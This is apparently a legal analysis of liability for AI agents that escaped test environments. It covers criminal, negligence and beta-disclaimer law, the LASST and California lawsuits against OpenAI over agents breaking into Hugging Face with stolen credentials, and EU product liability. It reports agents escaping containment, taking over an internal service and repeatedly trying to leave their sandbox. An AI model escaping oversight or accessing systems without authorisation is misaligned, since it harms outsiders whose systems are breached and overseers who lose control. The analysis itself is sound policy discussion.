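| How certain the court must be | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | More likely than not |
| Possible result | Fines, or prison for individuals | Compensation | Penalties and orders to change conduct |

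### Criminal law when nobody ordered the attack

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, so a prosecutor could easily show that the access was unauthorised. It would be harder to show this for the German wiki, because anyone could edit it.

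Intent is the main obstacle to prosecution. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, so they need a person who intended the access, or a company that acted through such a person. OpenAI's staff told the agents to break into a simulated network but tried to keep them inside it.

Someone who intends a program to break into computers is not excused because the program did it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He said he had not meant to do any damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, which was all the intent the law then required. OpenAI could accept that ruling and argue that it never meant its agents to enter other people's computers. According to McKay, legal experts have debated how hard it would be to bring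 charges, since prosecutors would have to address what the developers intended and whether their safeguards were reasonable.

A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI was reckless, meaning that it consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July after agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal service. This is a good argument for blaming the company, but it does not fit the statute well. The Act has an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to people who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

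Wilful blindness comes closer, because courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that a wilfully blind person must believe that something is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI's repairs before the restart count against wilful blindness, since a company avoiding the truth would probably not have rebuilt the service its agents had taken over. The knowledge was also spread among employees. A federal appeals court accepted in 1987 that a company knows the sum of what its employees know, but it is much harder to combine several people's partial knowledge into an intention that none of them had.

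Federal charges therefore look unlikely on the public evidence. McKay adds that President Trump wants AI companies to police one another. A legislature could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly run a hacking agent where it can reach other people's systems.

### Negligence when there were early warnings

To succeed in a negligence claim, someone harmed by a test has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. They do not have to show that the developer intended the harm.

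Duty is probably the easiest element to establish in California, where people generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others. OpenAI could foresee that a hacking agent on the open internet might attack somebody, even though it could not have known that its agents would choose Hugging Face.

A court can compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent to decide whether the developer breached its duty. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

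Suppose that better isolation costs $500,000 and would prevent nine in ten break-ins, each of which does $10 million of damage. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of a break-in at 1%, isolation prevents $90,000 of expected damage, and leaving it out isn't negligent. If agents have since escaped twice and the chance now looks more like 20%, isolation prevents $1.8 million, and leaving it out is negligent. The early warnings at OpenAI matter because, after such warnings, it can be negligent to run a test that was reasonable a few months earlier.

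OpenAI could argue that it responded by repairing every weakness it knew about. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable developer would also have monitored the agents' reasoning or found out why they kept trying to leave.

Causation seems fairly clear for Hugging Face, since the break-in the following weekend could not have happened if nobody had restarted the agents. It is less clear when a contractor's error opened the connection and the developer failed to check it. A court can find both companies at fault. Under California's rules, the victim can generally recover its full economic loss from either one, and the two companies can then dispute how to divide the cost.

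Damage may be the weakest element of a negligence claim. Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries and property damage, but usually not for purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company whose engineers spend a week investigating an AI agent's intrusion may have suffered only financial loss, especially if the agent copied files without damaging them.

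The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, normally if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. But they must prove that the access was intentional, and the Act rules out lawsuits over negligently designed software. Negligence law requires only carelessness, but it may not cover these losses.

### The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

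Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Hugging Face has not sued. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, relays CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

LASST relies on California's hacking law rather than the federal one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's wording, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". The quoted words fit a company whose software did the hacking. Because this is a civil case, LASST only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

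LASST still has to prove knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". As evidence, LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to switch off its safeguards against hacking and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

AB 316, a California law in force since January, helps LASST with a different problem by barring defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, and the law does not make an unexpected escape count as deliberate.

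LASST's own injury is unusual too. Only the owner or lessee of a computer can sue for damages under the state hacking law, so LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets anyone who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice ask for an order to stop it. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. That may be enough, because in 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer over the time the association's staff had spent responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

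The group is seeking court orders rather than damages. One would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. This would do little to prevent an escape that the company didn't expect. A second would forbid unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It would cover more conduct, but a judge would have to specify which practices it includes. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

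OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Press coverage that autumn reported no ruling, so the claims remain allegations.

### What a "beta" label can exclude

Companies usually supply unfinished products "as is". In the terms of service, they disclaim any promise that the product works and limit what they will pay if it fails, often to the fee the customer paid, which could be nothing for a free beta.

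Such terms are often effective between two businesses. If a company joins a trial of an AI scheduling tool and misses a meeting as a result, it has little to complain about, because it knew the tool might fail and accepted that risk in exchange for early access.

The terms can't exclude all liability, however. California does not enforce contracts that excuse someone's own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A warning may also be too vague to protect the developer. Users who read "This beta may contain errors" would not learn from it that an agent might delete their files, and a developer that knew of that danger would have trouble arguing that they accepted it.

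A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, so it doesn't bind a plumber who answers an agent's email or the owner of a server that an agent breaks into. An agreement between a developer and its testing contractor can settle which of them finally pays, but it can't take away the victim's claim against either. A developer that wants protection from claims by outsiders has to buy insurance or keep its agents away from outsiders.

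### California's investigation of OpenAI

An attorney general can act before any victim sues. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he demanded information from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state complained that OpenAI sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

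California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

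The state makes two kinds of claim. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it alleges among other things that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. It has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. The state also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares. Classic examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. OpenAI could argue that break-ins at particular companies are private wrongs, however many there are. The state answers that such agents could endanger critical infrastructure that everyone depends on.

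In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Other labs' failures are some evidence of which precautions were normal at the time, but they don't bear on whether OpenAI's statements about its own safety were true.

The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by both, the total is $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on computing to search its old records. If the court instead counts every person who saw a misleading statement, the penalty for a million people would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to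 give up any profits from the alleged violations and is seeking a court order to change its practices, which could matter more than the fine.

Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. In 2025 the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, which turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit foundation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Under OpenAI's commitments to the two states, this Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. On safety questions, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits.

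These commitments give the state a standard to hold OpenAI to, but a power to halt releases would not have stopped tests of a research prototype. If nobody told the committee about the warnings of May and June, the state might be able to argue that OpenAI also broke its agreement. The state's lawsuit relies instead on claims of unfair competition and public nuisance.

### The EU's new product liability rules

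The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. A person harmed by a product has to show that it was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. A free public beta offered to Europeans would therefore normally count, even though its developer calls it unfinished. A faulty chatbot update that the developer tries on 1% of European customers would normally count too, at least if the chatbot itself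 falls under the new rules or the update changes it substantially.

An unreleased model that OpenAI runs on its own computers has not reached the market. A victim's lawyer could instead argue that it was "put into service", which happens when a business first uses an unsold product in the EU. That would be hard to show for a hacking evaluation run on American servers, even if the agent attacked a computer in Berlin. A developer that ran the same test in Dublin would have a weaker defence, although it could argue that research isn't yet use of a product.

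The directive would not have helped Hugging Face anyway, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, which rules out most of what agents damaged in 2026. A chatbot user whose beta assistant erased their family photographs would have a much better claim, and a disclaimer could not remove it.

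Companies whose servers are damaged must rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025. A developer can therefore be strictly liable for a minor fault in a public beta but face only ordinary negligence rules for a dangerous prototype.

### Whether liability makes prior checks unnecessary

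The economist Steven Shavell found in 1984 that liability alone doesn't give people enough reason to take precautions when they can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued for it. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have good reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and nobody would need to approve their tests.

Many harms from live tests are too small for a lawsuit, such as the loss of twenty minutes of a plumber's time or the evenings that a wiki's volunteers spent deleting posts. A class action can combine small claims when a chatbot update harms thousands of users in the same way, but an agent may harm each stranger it contacts differently, which would make their claims harder to combine.

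Other victims never learn that they have a claim. Stanciuc reports that the state alleges OpenAI's agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The people in those records can sue only if someone tells them what happened, and if they are told late, evidence may already be lost. If one harm in five leads to a payment, a developer pays for only a fifth of the harm its tests cause.

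Very large harms also weaken the incentive to take precautions. Imagine a testing contractor with $20 million in assets whose evaluation has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A $1 million precaution would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected damage. But because the contractor can't lose more than its $20 million, the precaution would save it only $100,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to pay for the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help, provided insurers inspected the tests and charged more for dangerous ones.

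Even a victim with a large claim against a rich company needs evidence, and the defendant holds nearly all of it. METR and Redwood could not examine how OpenAI's staff responded to the warnings. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. A negligence case would depend largely on the answer. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and under the EU's new directive it can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses, but it cannot recover records that nobody kept.

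Defenders of liability reasonably reply that it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the system best. A regulator might require a sandbox design that is out of date within a year, whereas a developer that expects to pay for escapes can choose between better isolation, monitoring and shorter runs, and adjust its precautions as its models improve. Liability also covers tests that nobody thought were live, for which a company would never have applied for a permit.

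This is a strong argument against detailed rules on how to build a sandbox, but a weaker one against requiring someone to check that the sandbox is closed, because an outsider can do that without knowing more than the developer. Expertise and the threat of liability also failed to prevent the July break-in, although AB 316 had been in force for six months. Developers may take liability more seriously once a court has ordered one of them to pay damages.

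Some plaintiffs are asking judges to act before harm occurs. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of an earlier lawsuit. On 12 November, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Such cases are difficult because courts generally want to see an actual or imminent injury. If one succeeded, a judge would have to decide which tests may go ahead, with less technical help than a specialised regulator.
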